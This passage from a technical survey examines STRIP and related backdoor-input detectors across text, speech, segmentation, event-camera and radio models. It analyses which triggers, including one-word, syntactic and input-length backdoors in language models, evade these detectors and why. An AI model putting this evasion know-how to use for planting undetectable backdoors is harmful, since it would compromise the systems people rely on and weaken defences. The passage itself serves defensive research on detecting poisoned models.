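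The test by Kou and colleagues is easier to interpret. They set the threshold with 1,000 clean steps and checked it on 1,000 others, where STRIP flagged 1.1%, close enough to the 1% target for samples of that size. Under the same procedure, SCALE-UP, another baseline in their comparison, never flagged an input, because its scores can take only a few values and the threshold fell on the highest of them. A table that showed only its detection rate of zero would have made the method look unable to detect any trigger, when the cause was the combination of coarse scores and a strict threshold.

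A baseline result is most informative if the paper also gives the ASR, the number of copies, the blend weights and the rule for setting the threshold. Without these, a poor result shows only that one version of STRIP failed on one model, and a reader can't tell whether different weights would have worked. Readers need the same details to judge a very good result, as well as the sample size. *Temporal Poisoning* scores 150 inputs, and a detector that caught all 150 triggered inputs in a test of that size could still have a true FAR as high as 2%.

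## Adapting the test to text

STRIP blends images by adding their pixels, but there is no useful way to add two texts. A text classifier receives each word as a number, its place in a vocabulary list. Averaging word 200 and word 400 gives word 300, which is usually unrelated to either. The model converts each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that could be averaged, but a defender who sees only predictions can't access the embeddings. In STRIP-ViTA, Gao and colleagues therefore replace words instead of blending them. The entropy score and the threshold test stay the same.

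### Replacing words

To make one perturbed copy of a text, the program takes four steps:

1. Draw a text at random from the held-out clean set.
2. Rank the words of that text by TF-IDF.
3. Take the m highest-ranked words.
4. Put them in place of m words at random positions in the input.

Gao and colleagues set m to 70% of the input's words, so a 100-word film review keeps 30 of its own words and receives 70 from another review.

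TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) measures how characteristic a word w is of one text d in a collection:

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d) = \text{tf}(w,d)\times\log\frac{D}{D_w}$$

Here tf(w, d) is how often the word occurs in the text, D is the number of texts in the collection, and D_w is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, a word that occurs in every review scores log 1 = 0, however often it occurs in the text. With natural logarithms, a word found in 50 of the reviews scores 3.0 if it occurs once in the text and 6.0 if it occurs twice. So "dreadful" ranks above "the", and the copy receives words that are more likely to change the prediction.

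When the defender replaces 70% of the words, the ranking is not very selective. If the input and the drawn review each have 100 words, the defender takes 70 from the review, and the ranking mostly just excludes the most common ones. The ranking matters more when the defender replaces fewer words or draws from longer texts.

Padding can cause a bug in the code that replaces words. Many text classifiers need inputs of a fixed length, so programs fill up short texts with blanks. If a program picks 70 of 100 positions at random in a padded 40-word review, it writes about 42 of the new words into the blanks and roughly doubles the length of the text. It should choose positions only among the real words and base the number of replacements on how many real words there are.

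### Drawing from the opposite class

When a task has only two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, about half the drawn texts share the input's class. This lowers the scores of clean inputs, as same-class overlays do for images.

Gao and colleagues fix this by classifying the input first and then drawing words only from texts in the other class. If the model classifies a review as positive, every copy gets words from negative reviews. The defender must then know the class of each held-out text, which the original test did not require, but the model's own predictions on those texts should usually be accurate enough.

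This change lowered the FAR from 10.3% to 2.05% at an FRR of 3% in a test on IMDB film reviews with an LSTM classifier. The thresholds rose by 61% to 86%, depending on the FRR, which is fairly close to the doubling expected if same-class copies had contributed almost no entropy.

The remedy may also help with copies that have lost the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes the model classify a negative review as positive. Each copy receives negative words, so a copy without the trigger has nothing positive left in it, and the model may confidently predict "negative". STRIP's formula measures confidence, not agreement, so such a copy lowers the score and counts as suspicious even though the prediction has changed.

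### Results on reviews and complaints

To sort the consumer complaints into ten categories, Gao and colleagues used an LSTM and a one-dimensional convolutional network, which slides small filters along the text to detect short runs of words. The trigger was seven words for the reviews and ten for the complaints, each word at its own fixed position. The ASR was 100% for the reviews, 99.54% for the complaint LSTM and 99.94% for the convolutional network. The table gives the FAR with 100 copies per input.

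| Classifier | 5% FRR | 3% FRR | 1% FRR | 0.5% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, LSTM, words from both classes | 6.50% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 32.6% |
| Reviews, LSTM, words from the opposite class | 0.65% | 2.05% | 7.10% | 19.9% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 1.30% | 3.50% | 19.6% | 36.9% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | 0.05% | 0.15% | 6.10% | 13.1% |

The paper's abstract gives an average FAR of 1.1% for text at an FRR of 3%. This is the mean of 2.05% and 0.15% and excludes the complaint LSTM, which would raise the average to 1.9%.

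Lowering the FRR raises the FAR steeply. Going from an FRR of 3% to 1% multiplies the FAR by more than five for the complaint LSTM and by about 40 for the convolutional network. Failed triggers can't be the reason, since fewer than 1% fail. Stray low-entropy clean texts can pull a strict threshold down, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the triggered texts themselves score high. For the LSTM, the threshold at an FRR of 0.5% was 0.34 bits, and 36.9% of triggered complaints scored above it, whereas the triggered photographs in the main image experiments scored practically zero.

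The convolutional network had a lower FAR than the LSTM at every setting, and Gao and colleagues suggest that choosing this architecture could make detection easier. But they compared only one model of each kind, which is too little evidence to choose an architecture for that reason.

They also planted ten triggers, all targeting the same class, in one LSTM that classifies complaints. At an FRR of 3%, the FAR stayed below 2% for each trigger. But this model classified only 64% of clean complaints correctly, against 78.9% for a model without a backdoor, so a customer who tested its accuracy would probably have rejected it.

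### How much of the trigger survives

Blending fades a trigger in every copy. Word replacement deletes some of the trigger's words outright and leaves the others at full strength. If the defender replaces a share r of the words, each trigger word survives with probability 1 − r. For a trigger of k words, the approximate chances are

$$P(\text{no trigger word left}) = r^k, \qquad P(\text{whole trigger left}) = (1-r)^k$$

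Using a one-word trigger as their example, Gao and colleagues write that the prediction will hold "as long as the trigger word is not replaced". With 70% of the words replaced, the trigger survives in only 30% of copies. If the other 70% behave like copies of a clean text, a triggered input's score is about 0.7 times what it would be without the trigger. If clean complaints averaged 1 bit, triggered ones would average 0.7, well above the 0.43-bit threshold that the complaint LSTM had at an FRR of 1%, and STRIP would miss most of them.

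At least part of the seven-word IMDB trigger survives more often than a single-word trigger does. Only about 8% of copies lose all seven words (0.7⁷), and an average copy keeps two. But the complete trigger survives in only about one copy in 5,000. The expectation that the trigger will mostly survive is therefore wrong for a single word, and it holds for seven words only if a fragment is enough to activate the backdoor.

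The published error rates show that a fragment of the trigger is often not enough to fix the model's prediction. The ten-word complaint trigger disappears entirely from fewer than 3% of copies. If the model were maximally uncertain on those copies, at 3.32 bits each, and certain on all the others, the average score would be below 0.1 bits. With the LSTM, over a third of triggered complaints scored above 0.34 bits, so the model must have been unsure about many copies that still contained part of the trigger.

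The words around a surviving trigger seem to matter much less. The paper that introduced *RAP* (robustness-aware perturbations) inserted a one-word trigger into texts of random words. The backdoored model predicted the target class 99.56% of the time, compared with 99.99% when the trigger was in ordinary product reviews.

Gao and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the complaint data with triggers of 1 to 15 words. The table combines some of their attack success rates with the survival figures for 70% replacement.

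| Words in the trigger | ASR | Copies with at least one trigger word left | Average number of trigger words left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.86% | 30% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 98.09% | 51% | 0.6 |
| 3 | 97.44% | 66% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 97.91% | 83% | 1.5 |
| 7 | 99.07% | 92% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 99.94% | 97% | 3.0 |
| 15 | 99.97% | 99.5% | 4.5 |

The FAR fell as the trigger got longer, which Gao and colleagues take as more evidence that stronger attacks are easier to detect. The one-word trigger fits that explanation, since it failed on 30% of inputs and many of the texts that STRIP missed were presumably harmless. From two words upwards, though, the ASR barely changes, while the share of copies that keep some of the trigger nearly doubles. That increase more plausibly explains why a ten-word trigger is easier to catch than a two-word one.

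A longer trigger is no more likely to survive word replacement if the model relies on just one of its words. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted the same short phrase in two small language models. One learned to respond to a single distinctive term in the phrase, and the other to its ordinary first word. Swapping one word for another hardly weakened a longer trigger made of common words. If a defender replaces 70% of the words in each copy, a trigger that depends on one distinctive term will be destroyed in 70% of the copies. Nobody can tell in advance whether a model has learned this kind of trigger.

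Replacing fewer words helps preserve the trigger, but it also keeps clean texts closer to the originals, so their prediction entropy falls too. The best share of words to replace depends on the length of the texts and on the trigger, which the defender has never seen.

### Tests with one-word and one-sentence triggers

*RAP* compares its method with STRIP on the language model BERT, trained for two-class tasks. The trigger was a single word or a single sentence, chosen as the least conspicuous attack. STRIP made 20 copies of each input and replaced some of the words in each copy with words from classes other than the target. The table shows STRIP's FAR with the threshold set for an FRR of 1%, followed in brackets by the share of words replaced. In the last column, the attacker changed only the trigger word's embedding.

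| Dataset (average words per text) | Sentence | Single word | Single word, embedding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews (229) | 27.8% (5%) | 3.9% (40%) | 1.1% (40%) |
| Yelp business reviews (135) | 31.0% (5%) | 31.4% (60%) | 48.0% (60%) |
| Amazon product reviews (78) | 1.4% (5%) | 5.1% (5%) | 23.0% (30%) |
| Twitter, offensive posts (17) | 29.9% (5%) | 10.7% (5%) | 87.9% (5%) |
| Jigsaw, toxic comments (64) | 82.8% (60%) | 72.8% (70%) | 68.8% (70%) |

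STRIP missed 35% of triggered texts on average, although every attack had an attack success rate (ASR) above 95%. The trigger it missed most often had an ASR of 99.91%, so a strong attack on text is not necessarily easy to detect.

These figures overstate how well STRIP would work in practice. The researchers tried shares from 5% to 90% for each combination of dataset and attack, and reported the one that detected best. A real defender couldn't choose the share this way, because they would have no triggered texts to test it on. The best share ranged from 5% to 70%, and could differ between triggers on the same dataset. On Amazon reviews, it was 5% for one kind of single-word trigger and 30% for the other.

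Some of the shares of words replaced make sense given how likely the trigger is to survive. The trigger sentence used on IMDB has 14 words, so it stays whole in about half the copies when 5% of a review is replaced, but almost never when 70% is. On Twitter, 5% of a 17-word post is about one word, and replacing it leaves the trigger intact in most copies but hardly disturbs a clean post.

The IMDB results are harder to explain. Replacing 40% of the words removes a one-word trigger from two copies in five, yet STRIP missed only 1% to 4% of the inputs with triggers. The *RAP* paper assumes that copies without the trigger have high entropy, like copies of clean texts. Many of them may not, because a negative review full of other negative words is still clearly negative.

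RAP adds a word instead of replacing any, so the trigger stays in the text. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts its embedding until putting it at the front of a clean text lowers the probability of one protected class, typically by 0.1 to 0.3. With the trigger still present, the same word should hardly lower that probability for a triggered text. RAP missed at most 1.4% of triggered texts in 14 of the 15 tests and 9.7% in the other. However, the defender needs access to the embeddings and a good idea of which class an attacker would target.

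ONION, the other detector in the comparison, deletes words that make a sentence improbable according to a language model. It missed between 94% and 100% of the natural-looking trigger sentences. STRIP did better on all five datasets because it doesn't depend on the trigger looking odd. Neither method was consistently better on single-word triggers.

Customers often train a downloaded model further on their own clean data before using it. In the *RAP* experiments, this did not remove the backdoors, whose attack success rate stayed above 96%. STRIP was poor at detecting the triggered inputs in these models. On models poisoned with Yelp data and then trained on IMDB, it missed 46% of inputs with two trigger words and 58% of those with a trigger sentence, while RAP missed 0.6% and 2.2%.

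*Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) reports that RAP fails when the attacker has changed only the trigger word's embedding and the user then trains the model on clean data. The trigger then affects the prediction so weakly that RAP's added word lowers the probability for triggered texts as well as clean ones. The paper also found that the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes between input and output, work better for detection than the output probabilities that STRIP and RAP use, but a defender needs access to the model's internals to read them.

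A trigger can also be a sentence structure with no fixed words. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) tested STRIP and RAP on such triggers, and neither ever caught more than half of the triggered texts. STRIP may well fail because putting words from other texts at random positions breaks up the grammar, and the trigger with it. That can't explain why RAP failed too, since RAP adds only one word at the front, which leaves most of the structure intact.

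### Triggers split between an image and a question

Visual question-answering models receive a picture and a question about it. An attacker can split the trigger between the two, with a patch in the picture and a word in the question, so the backdoor activates only when both are present. In *TIJO*, Sur, Sikka and colleagues (2023) ran STRIP-ViTA on models with such backdoors. They blended the picture with another and replaced 70%, 50% or 30% of the words in the question.

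At an FRR of 10%, the FAR was 77%, 65% and 67% respectively. At an FRR of 1%, it was between 89% and 95%. Flagging inputs at random would give FARs of 90% and 99%, so the score carries some information, but far too little for a usable detector.

Part of the reason is that both halves of the trigger have to survive in the same copy. If the defender replaces half of the question, half the copies lose a one-word key before blending has any effect on the patch. Replacing only 30% should have helped, but the result was no better than at 50%, presumably because clean questions changed less too. The difference between the two settings is also smaller than the variation that Sur and colleagues report for each.

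Their main criticism is that STRIP-ViTA handles one kind of input at a time. A defender could make use of this by changing only the picture and leaving the question intact. Every copy would then contain the trigger word, and only the patch would have to survive the blending. The drawback is that clean inputs are disturbed less, which matters for questions the model can answer without relying much on the picture.

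### Models that write text

A generative language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, rather than for a short list of classes. STRIP's formula requires a single set of probabilities per copy, so researchers have to decide which ones to use.

The *MetaBackdoor* tests used the entropy of the first token the model writes. Unlike the copies in STRIP-ViTA, each copy kept the whole input and added about 60 tokens of clean text, so no trigger word would be lost. But the trigger was the input's length, and the backdoor activated when the input reached 90 tokens.

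*MetaBackdoor* reports the average entropy for inputs of different lengths, in a model with the backdoor and one without. For inputs of 25 to 34 tokens, the two averages were almost the same, at 1.04 and 0.98 bits. For inputs of 65 to 70 tokens, the entropy was 0.01 bits with the backdoor and 0.79 without.

None of these inputs was long enough to trigger the backdoor, but the added text pushed the copies past 90 tokens and activated it. STRIP would have flagged harmless inputs, and anyone who examined them for a trigger would have found nothing. The alarms would still have been a useful sign that something was wrong with the model. STRIP-ViTA replaces words, which keeps the length of the text roughly constant, so it should not activate this backdoor in short inputs and should leave the trigger intact in inputs that are long enough.

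Other detectors monitor the answer as the model writes it, instead of testing altered copies of the input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, argue that methods designed for classification are poorly suited to generative models because the range of possible outputs is so large and running the model many times takes too long. Their detector raises an alarm when the model writes more than ten tokens in a row, each with a probability above 99%.

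The reasoning is that the attacker's chosen output appears in the training data far more often than any normal answer. If 10% of 10,000 examples contain it and training goes through the data three times, the model trains on it 3,000 times and on each clean example three times. The model then generates the attacker's text with very little uncertainty, whereas a normal answer usually contains points where several continuations are plausible.

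In tests on three language models, Wang and colleagues report that ConfGuard caught nearly all triggered inputs in most settings, with few false alarms. Like STRIP, ConfGuard uses confidence as the warning sign, but it measures confidence along one answer instead of across many altered inputs, so it adds almost no delay. The method relies on the attacker wanting a fixed text of more than ten tokens. A backdoor that changes a single word, such as "approve" instead of "reject", would not produce a long enough run of high-confidence tokens to be detected. Clean answers that quote a well-known passage or standard code might produce such a run and cause a false alarm.

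## Adapting the test to audio and to other signals and outputs

Sound is easier to blend than text because recordings can be added together. A digital recording is a list of numbers that track air pressure over time, and adding two such lists gives roughly what a microphone would pick up if both sounds played at once. In the audio version of STRIP-ViTA, Gao and colleagues make each perturbed copy by adding a randomly drawn clean recording to the input. The model classifies each sum, and the entropy score and threshold work as they do for images.

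Many audio models convert the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of the sound's energy at each frequency and moment. The program should add the waveforms before this conversion, because the spectrogram of two sounds together is not the sum of their separate spectrograms.

### Results on spoken digits

Gao and colleagues tested the method on the words "zero" to "nine" from Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings by many speakers. They used a one-dimensional convolutional network and a two-dimensional one that works on spectrograms. The trigger was randomly generated noise that lasted the whole second and sounded like background noise. The attack success rate was 98.36% for the one-dimensional network and 99.43% for the two-dimensional one. Both networks classified clean recordings about as accurately as models without a backdoor (86.6% and 96.6%).

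The table gives the results with 100 copies per input. The columns headed "working triggers" leave out missed recordings that the model did not assign to the target class.

| FRR | 1D threshold (bits) | 1D FAR, all triggers | 1D FAR, working triggers | 2D threshold (bits) | 2D FAR, all triggers | 2D FAR, working triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.096 | 4.05% | 2.40% | 0.048 | 4.65% | 4.65% |
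| 3% | 0.066 | 5.30% | 3.55% | 0.036 | 5.45% | 5.45% |
| 1% | 0.036 | 7.10% | 5.35% | 0.018 | 7.80% | 7.75% |
| 0.5% | 0.019 | 9.85% | 8.05% | 0.014 | 9.35% | 9.25% |

The paper's abstract gives an average FAR of 3.55% for audio at an FRR of 3%, and Gao and colleagues repeat this figure in the 2022 journal version. It covers only the one-dimensional network and excludes failed triggers. The average over both networks is 4.5%, or 5.4% when failed triggers are included.

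Lowering the FRR from 3% to 1% raises the FAR less for audio than for text, by a factor of about 1.4 compared with more than five for the complaint LSTM. But the thresholds are very low, as on MNIST. At an FRR of 1%, a triggered recording passes as clean on the one-dimensional network if the model is evenly split between two digits on just four of the 100 copies. The model evidently classifies some clean words with confidence whatever recording STRIP adds. A likely reason is that a quiet overlay hardly affects a loud word.

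Gao and colleagues also varied the length of the trigger on the one-dimensional network. They expected longer triggers to be stronger, but the ASR did not rise steadily with length. It was 96.45% for 300 ms, 95.27% for 500 ms, 95.91% for 700 ms and 98.36% for the full 1,000 ms. The FAR was lower overall for the shortest and longest triggers, which had the highest ASRs. They take this as further support for their view that stronger attacks are easier to detect. The results fit that view, but they come from four models whose triggers also differed in their position in the recording.

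Another model classified audio with a noise in the first half-second as "zero" and audio with a noise in the second half as "one". At an FRR of 3%, the FAR was 3.65% for the first noise and 2.45% for the second, so a second trigger did not make detection harder.

### Leaving out triggers that failed

STRIP missed 106 of 2,000 triggered recordings, or 5.30%. Counting only the 71 that the model assigned to the target class lowers the rate to 3.55%. Most of the other 35 kept their correct label. With an attack success rate of 98.36%, about 33 of 2,000 triggers should fail, so STRIP apparently missed nearly every trigger that failed on this network.

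For the two-dimensional network, however, leaving out failed triggers changed nothing at an FRR of 3%. The trigger should have failed on about 11 of the 2,000 recordings, so STRIP must have flagged them. A trigger that fails on the original recording can still produce confident predictions on the blended copies.

Leaving out failed triggers is fair if the operator wants to know how many attacks succeed despite the test. It is less fair as a measure of how well STRIP recognises triggers, because even a failed trigger is evidence of an attack, and flagging it would have exposed the backdoor. The corrected audio rates are also not comparable with rates that include failures, such as those Gao and colleagues report for text triggers of different lengths.

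Each corrected rate corresponds to a whole number of recordings out of 2,000, so Gao and colleagues evidently removed recordings whose trigger failed from the misses but kept them in the total. For the one-dimensional network, dividing by the roughly 1,967 recordings with working triggers instead gives 3.6%, which is hardly different. With a weak trigger, which fails more often, the choice of total can change the result substantially.

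In one of their own experiments, they planted two noises that both made the model predict "zero", and the FAR for the second noise stayed almost constant at every FRR. They explain that only 5 of the 2,000 triggered recordings still worked, and that those five always scored above the threshold. The resulting FAR of 0.25% looks excellent, but the test missed 100% of the recordings whose trigger worked.

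This explanation is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' other numbers, though. Across all triggers, the FAR was 17.65% at an FRR of 0.5% and 6.95% at 5%, so STRIP flagged 82% to 93% of these recordings. If 1,995 of them had behaved like clean speech, it would have flagged only a few percent. Perhaps they meant that only five of the *missed* recordings still worked. In that case the low corrected rate is reasonable, because few successful attacks got through. But then at least 348 of the 2,000 triggers must have failed, so the ASR was 83% or lower. Gao and colleagues describe their attacks as having an ASR above 95%.

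Reporting three counts would have prevented the confusion: how many triggers worked, how many STRIP missed, and how many both worked and were missed. Readers could then have calculated whichever rate they needed.

### Controlling the loudness of the overlay

The detector in *SpeechGuard*, called S-STRIP, changes how the program adds the recordings. According to the paper, the original method ignores the strength of the input, which spreads energy unevenly across the perturbed copies. S-STRIP scales each overlay so that the input is always louder by the same ratio. With x for the input and p for the overlay, a copy is x + αp, where

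$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_t x(t)^2}{10^{q/10}\,\sum_t p(t)^2}}$$

The sums are the energies of the two recordings, and q is the chosen signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. *SpeechGuard* sets q to 10, which gives the input ten times the energy of the scaled overlay. If the two recordings have equal energy before scaling, α is 0.32. It falls to 0.16 if the overlay has four times the energy of the input, and rises to 0.63 if the overlay has a quarter of it.

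This overlay is much weaker than in plain addition, where two equally loud recordings have a ratio of 0 decibels. As with images, a weaker overlay disturbs both the trigger and clean inputs less. The formula counts the trigger as part of the input, so a loud trigger also makes the overlay louder. A trigger with 1% of the input's energy has a tenth of the overlay's energy. A program also has to skip silent overlays, because they would cause a division by zero.

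The score is the same average entropy as in STRIP. The researchers drew overlays from 100 recordings and set the threshold with 1,000 clean ones. They tested ten commands from a later version of Speech Commands and the spoken digits of AudioMNIST, each with a two-dimensional convolutional network and with Att-LSTM, which adds a recurrent part and an attention mechanism. The triggers were random noise, an environmental sound such as a whistle, and a pulse at 6 kHz. Most people can hear 6 kHz, although the paper calls the pulse ultrasonic and inaudible. The ASR was above 99.5% in every case. The table shows the FAR at an FRR of 1%, then at 5%.

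| Dataset and model | Random noise | Environmental sound | 6 kHz pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Commands, convolutional | 0% / 0% | 1.50% / 0.75% | 0.70% / 0.10% |
| Speech Commands, Att-LSTM | 2.90% / 2.55% | 16.10% / 6.50% | 9.95% / 5.20% |
| AudioMNIST, convolutional | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 1.5% / 0.1% |
| AudioMNIST, Att-LSTM | 5.85% / 5.55% | 11.40% / 10.00% | 7.30% / 6.30% |

The results depend more on the model than on the trigger. At an FRR of 1%, the average FAR is 0.6% for the convolutional networks and 8.9% for Att-LSTM, even though the triggers worked almost perfectly on both. This is hard to reconcile with the STRIP-ViTA paper's claim that the method is insensitive to architecture. On AudioMNIST, allowing five times the FRR hardly lowers the FAR for Att-LSTM, so most of the missed recordings must have scores well inside the clean range.

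*SpeechGuard* doesn't compare its method with unmodified STRIP, so its results don't show whether the fixed loudness ratio improves detection. Its convolutional networks did better than those of Gao and colleagues, but the recordings, models and noises also differed. A defender can compare the two ways of adding recordings on their own model.

When S-STRIP flags a recording, *SpeechGuard* tries to remove the trigger instead of rejecting the input. A second network learns a mask that silences the parts of the spectrogram where the trigger is stronger than the speech. This cut the attack success rate to below 10% in all twelve tests, and the model then recognised between 61% and 95% of the cleaned recordings correctly. A false alarm no longer causes a clean input to be rejected, but it can still reduce accuracy. Passing clean speech through the masks trained for random noise lowered it by 14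 to 36 percentage points. Training also requires a copy of each triggered recording without the trigger. A defender who catches a triggered recording in service doesn't have that copy, and another recording of the same word won't line up exactly with the triggered one.

*SpeechGuard* only covers models that choose from ten words. A model that transcribes whole sentences has no single list of class probabilities, which is the same problem as with the text-writing models in the previous section.

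### Triggers in the voice itself

All these triggers are sounds added to the speech. *EmoBack* (2024) instead used the emotion in the voice as the trigger, and tested STRIP-ViTA on models that identify the speaker. Detection required an impractically high FRR. Sad voices seemed slightly easier to detect than other emotions, but not by enough to make the test usable.

The researchers presume that STRIP-ViTA works better against static triggers, which have fixed properties in the frequency domain, than against dynamic ones. This is plausible because adding a second voice leaves a steady tone in place but can obscure an emotional tone, which depends on the pitch, rhythm and volume of the whole utterance. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) reports that the entropies of clean and triggered recordings largely overlapped on two other speech models, with only a slight shift among the lowest scores.

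### One entropy value per pixel

For some tasks, the perturbation can stay the same but the score has to change. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. A backdoor may make it label the pixels of one car as road without changing the other labels. The model returns class probabilities for each pixel, so a program can compute an entropy value for each one, but it then has to reduce this entropy map to a single score for the image.

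In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested STRIP against nine attacks on segmentation models for driving scenes, using 250 clean and 250 triggered images. STRIP's AUC was between 0.43 and 0.52, no better than guessing, and it caught at most 11% of triggered images. One attack had a success rate of only 18%, so missing it means little, but the other eight had success rates between 79% and 98%.

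The reported accuracies are less reliable than the AUC. Against one attack, STRIP caught 3.6% of triggered images and reportedly classified 63.6% of all images correctly. If half the images were triggered, its accuracy could not have exceeded 51.8%, even with no false alarms. The accuracies reported for three other attacks have the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure by the local nature of the attacks, which change some pixels and leave the image as a whole looking normal. If the program averages the map, the arithmetic supports them. Write H_{n,j} for the entropy of pixel j in copy n and P for the number of pixels:

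$$H = \frac{1}{N P}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{P} H_{n,j}$$

If a car covers 2% of the image and the trigger lowers the entropy of the car's pixels from 1 bit to zero, the image's score falls by 0.02 bits. In the original image experiments, the scores of clean inputs had standard deviations of 0.07 to 0.31 bits, so a drop of 0.02 would be hard to distinguish from normal variation between images.

The overlays may also cause a problem, because driving scenes tend to have road at the bottom and sky at the top. Blending two of them often puts road on road, so the model can stay confident about large areas of a clean image, much as a classifier does when the overlay shows the same class as the input. If an attack relabels a car as road, an overlay with road in that place supports the false label with or without a trigger.

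Scoring each region of the image separately would avoid the dilution. The program could divide the image into tiles or predicted objects, compute an entropy for each, and look for a region whose predictions stay unusually constant for its class and position. The threshold would have to account for the number of regions, because a clean image with more regions is more likely to contain one with low entropy by chance. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a score. They adapted two other detectors, TeCo and Beatrix, which also performed close to chance in most settings, so the difficulty is not unique to STRIP.

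### Signals with a time axis

An event camera outputs a stream of events instead of whole pictures. Each event marks a change in brightness at one pixel and records its position, time and direction (brighter or darker). Researchers often process these streams with spiking neural networks. The artificial neurons in these networks accumulate input over time and fire when it reaches a threshold, so the timing of the events matters as well as their number.

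The triggers in *Temporal Poisoning* change only the timing of events. Every pixel still records the same number of events, so summing a recording over time gives the same picture with or without the trigger. The researchers divided each recording into 16 time steps and built two versions of STRIP. One adds the input and a clean recording step by step. The other sums each recording over time, combines the two totals, and spreads the result evenly over the 16 steps.

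The version that adds up the events first cannot work, because it erases the trigger before the copies reach the model. At an FRR of 1%, it caught 1% of triggered inputs in all 18 combinations of trigger, dataset and model, the same as random flagging would. The version that keeps the time steps could have worked but did little better. It caught at most 2% in 17 combinations and 8% in the other, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

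Six of the 18 combinations provide little evidence about STRIP because they use a trigger whose ASR never exceeded 22%. The failures on the other triggers are informative because at least one of those triggers had an ASR of 100% in five of the six pairings of dataset and model.

*Temporal Poisoning* attributes the failure of the step-by-step version to the clean recording, whose events hide the altered timing. If a trigger packs all events into one of the 16 steps, adding a clean recording with equally many events spread evenly over time lowers that step's share from 100% to 53% and puts events in the 15 steps that should be empty. Moving events to other pixels without changing their times would leave this trigger intact, though it might destroy one that depends on position.

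The researchers also built a detector that doesn't use the model and looks only at how the events are distributed over time. At the same FRR, it caught every input with either of the two stronger triggers and 93–94% of those with the weakest. They chose its measurements to pick up the changes these triggers make to that distribution, and they caution that an attacker could design a trigger that leaves those measurements unchanged.

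### Radio signals

Radio transmitters encode data by varying a wave in one of several standard ways, called modulation schemes, and some receivers use a neural network to recognise the scheme. In *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification*, Salmi and Bogucka (2026) studied a backdoor in a network that distinguishes 11 schemes. The trigger is a distortion from the transmitter's power amplifier, and the attack success rate was around 95%.

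Under STRIP, clean signals had an average entropy of 1.83 and triggered ones 1.81, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. If the values are in bits, the maximum for 11 classes is 3.46. Salmi and Bogucka reason that the trigger changes the signal's amplitude but not its semantic structure, so perturbing a triggered signal does not produce the low entropy typical of digital triggers.

A simpler explanation is that the perturbation destroyed the trigger. Both averages are high, so the model was also unsure about the perturbed copies of triggered signals, though it almost always assigned the original triggered signals to the target class. This trigger depends on amplitude, which changes everywhere when another signal is added. Salmi and Bogucka do not specify the perturbation, its strength or the number of copies, so their result doesn't establish whether a weaker perturbation would have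 worked. As with speech, the obvious setting to vary is the ratio between the two signals' power.

Perturbing inputs with moderate noise might not make this model uncertain about signals without the trigger, because it was trained on signals with signal-to-noise ratios from −8 to 18 decibels and has learned to classify noisy ones.

### Checking the perturbation and the score separately

For a new kind of data, both the perturbation and the score have to fit: the perturbation must unsettle clean inputs but spare the trigger, and the score must measure the part of the output an attacker would change. Poor detection alone does not reveal which of the two is at fault. A developer can find out by planting a backdoor in a test copy of the model and taking three measurements:

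1. The entropy of clean inputs before and after the perturbation. If it hardly rises, the perturbation is too weak or the overlays resemble the inputs too closely.
2. The share of a triggered input's copies on which the model still gives the attacker's output. If this is low, the perturbation is destroying the trigger, and a different score won't help.
3. The detection rate at a fixed FRR. If clean outputs change, most triggered copies keep the attacker's output and detection is still poor, the score is the problem.

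For segmentation, the second measurement is the share of the attacked object's pixels that keep the false label. With that number, Zhang and colleagues could have determined whether blending removed the trigger or averaging over the image hid its effect.

The result applies only to the kinds of trigger the developer plants. A speech detector that detects a trigger made of a burst of noise may still miss one based on tone of voice, so the test copies should include both.

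## Triggers that work only on some classes

STRIP relies on the trigger working whatever else is in the image. A source-specific trigger works only when the image also has features of a class the attacker chose, and blending weakens those features even if the trigger stays visible. In the most informative tests of such triggers, STRIP had to flag between a fifth and three quarters of clean images to catch 95% of triggered ones.

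### One square, three backdoors

Suppose an attacker plants a backdoor in a digit classifier that is triggered by a white square. The table shows the model's predictions for three digits with the square on them.

| Digit with the square | Input-agnostic (target 7) | Source-specific (source 2, target 7) | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

The source-specific model has been trained so that the square changes its prediction only on the digit 2. In an all-to-all backdoor, the trigger works on every class, but each class has its own target. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) uses the usual version, in which the trigger moves each class to the next one in the list and the last class to the first. In all three cases, the square is the same on every digit. The next section covers triggers that differ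 for each input.

A trigger becomes source-specific when training also teaches the model to ignore it on other classes. Poisoning images of only one class isn't enough. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained traffic-sign models in which all the poisoned images came from a single class. The trigger worked on 99.6% of images from that class, but also on 54.6% of images across all classes and on 98.7% of random pictures that belonged to no class. The models had evidently learned to recognise the trigger separately from the sign. When Tang and colleagues also trained models to ignore the trigger on other classes, it worked on 96% to 98% of images from the source class and on 5% to 12% of images from other classes.

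### What blending does to the source class

When STRIP blends a 5 into an image of a 2 that carries the square, a model with the input-agnostic backdoor only has to recognise the square to predict 7. The source-specific model has learned that a square on a 2 means 7 but a square on a 5 means 5, and the blended image contains a faded 2 and a faded 5. The model may predict 7, predict 5 or split its probability between classes. Blending in another 2 supports the trigger, while a 7 adds direct evidence for the target class.

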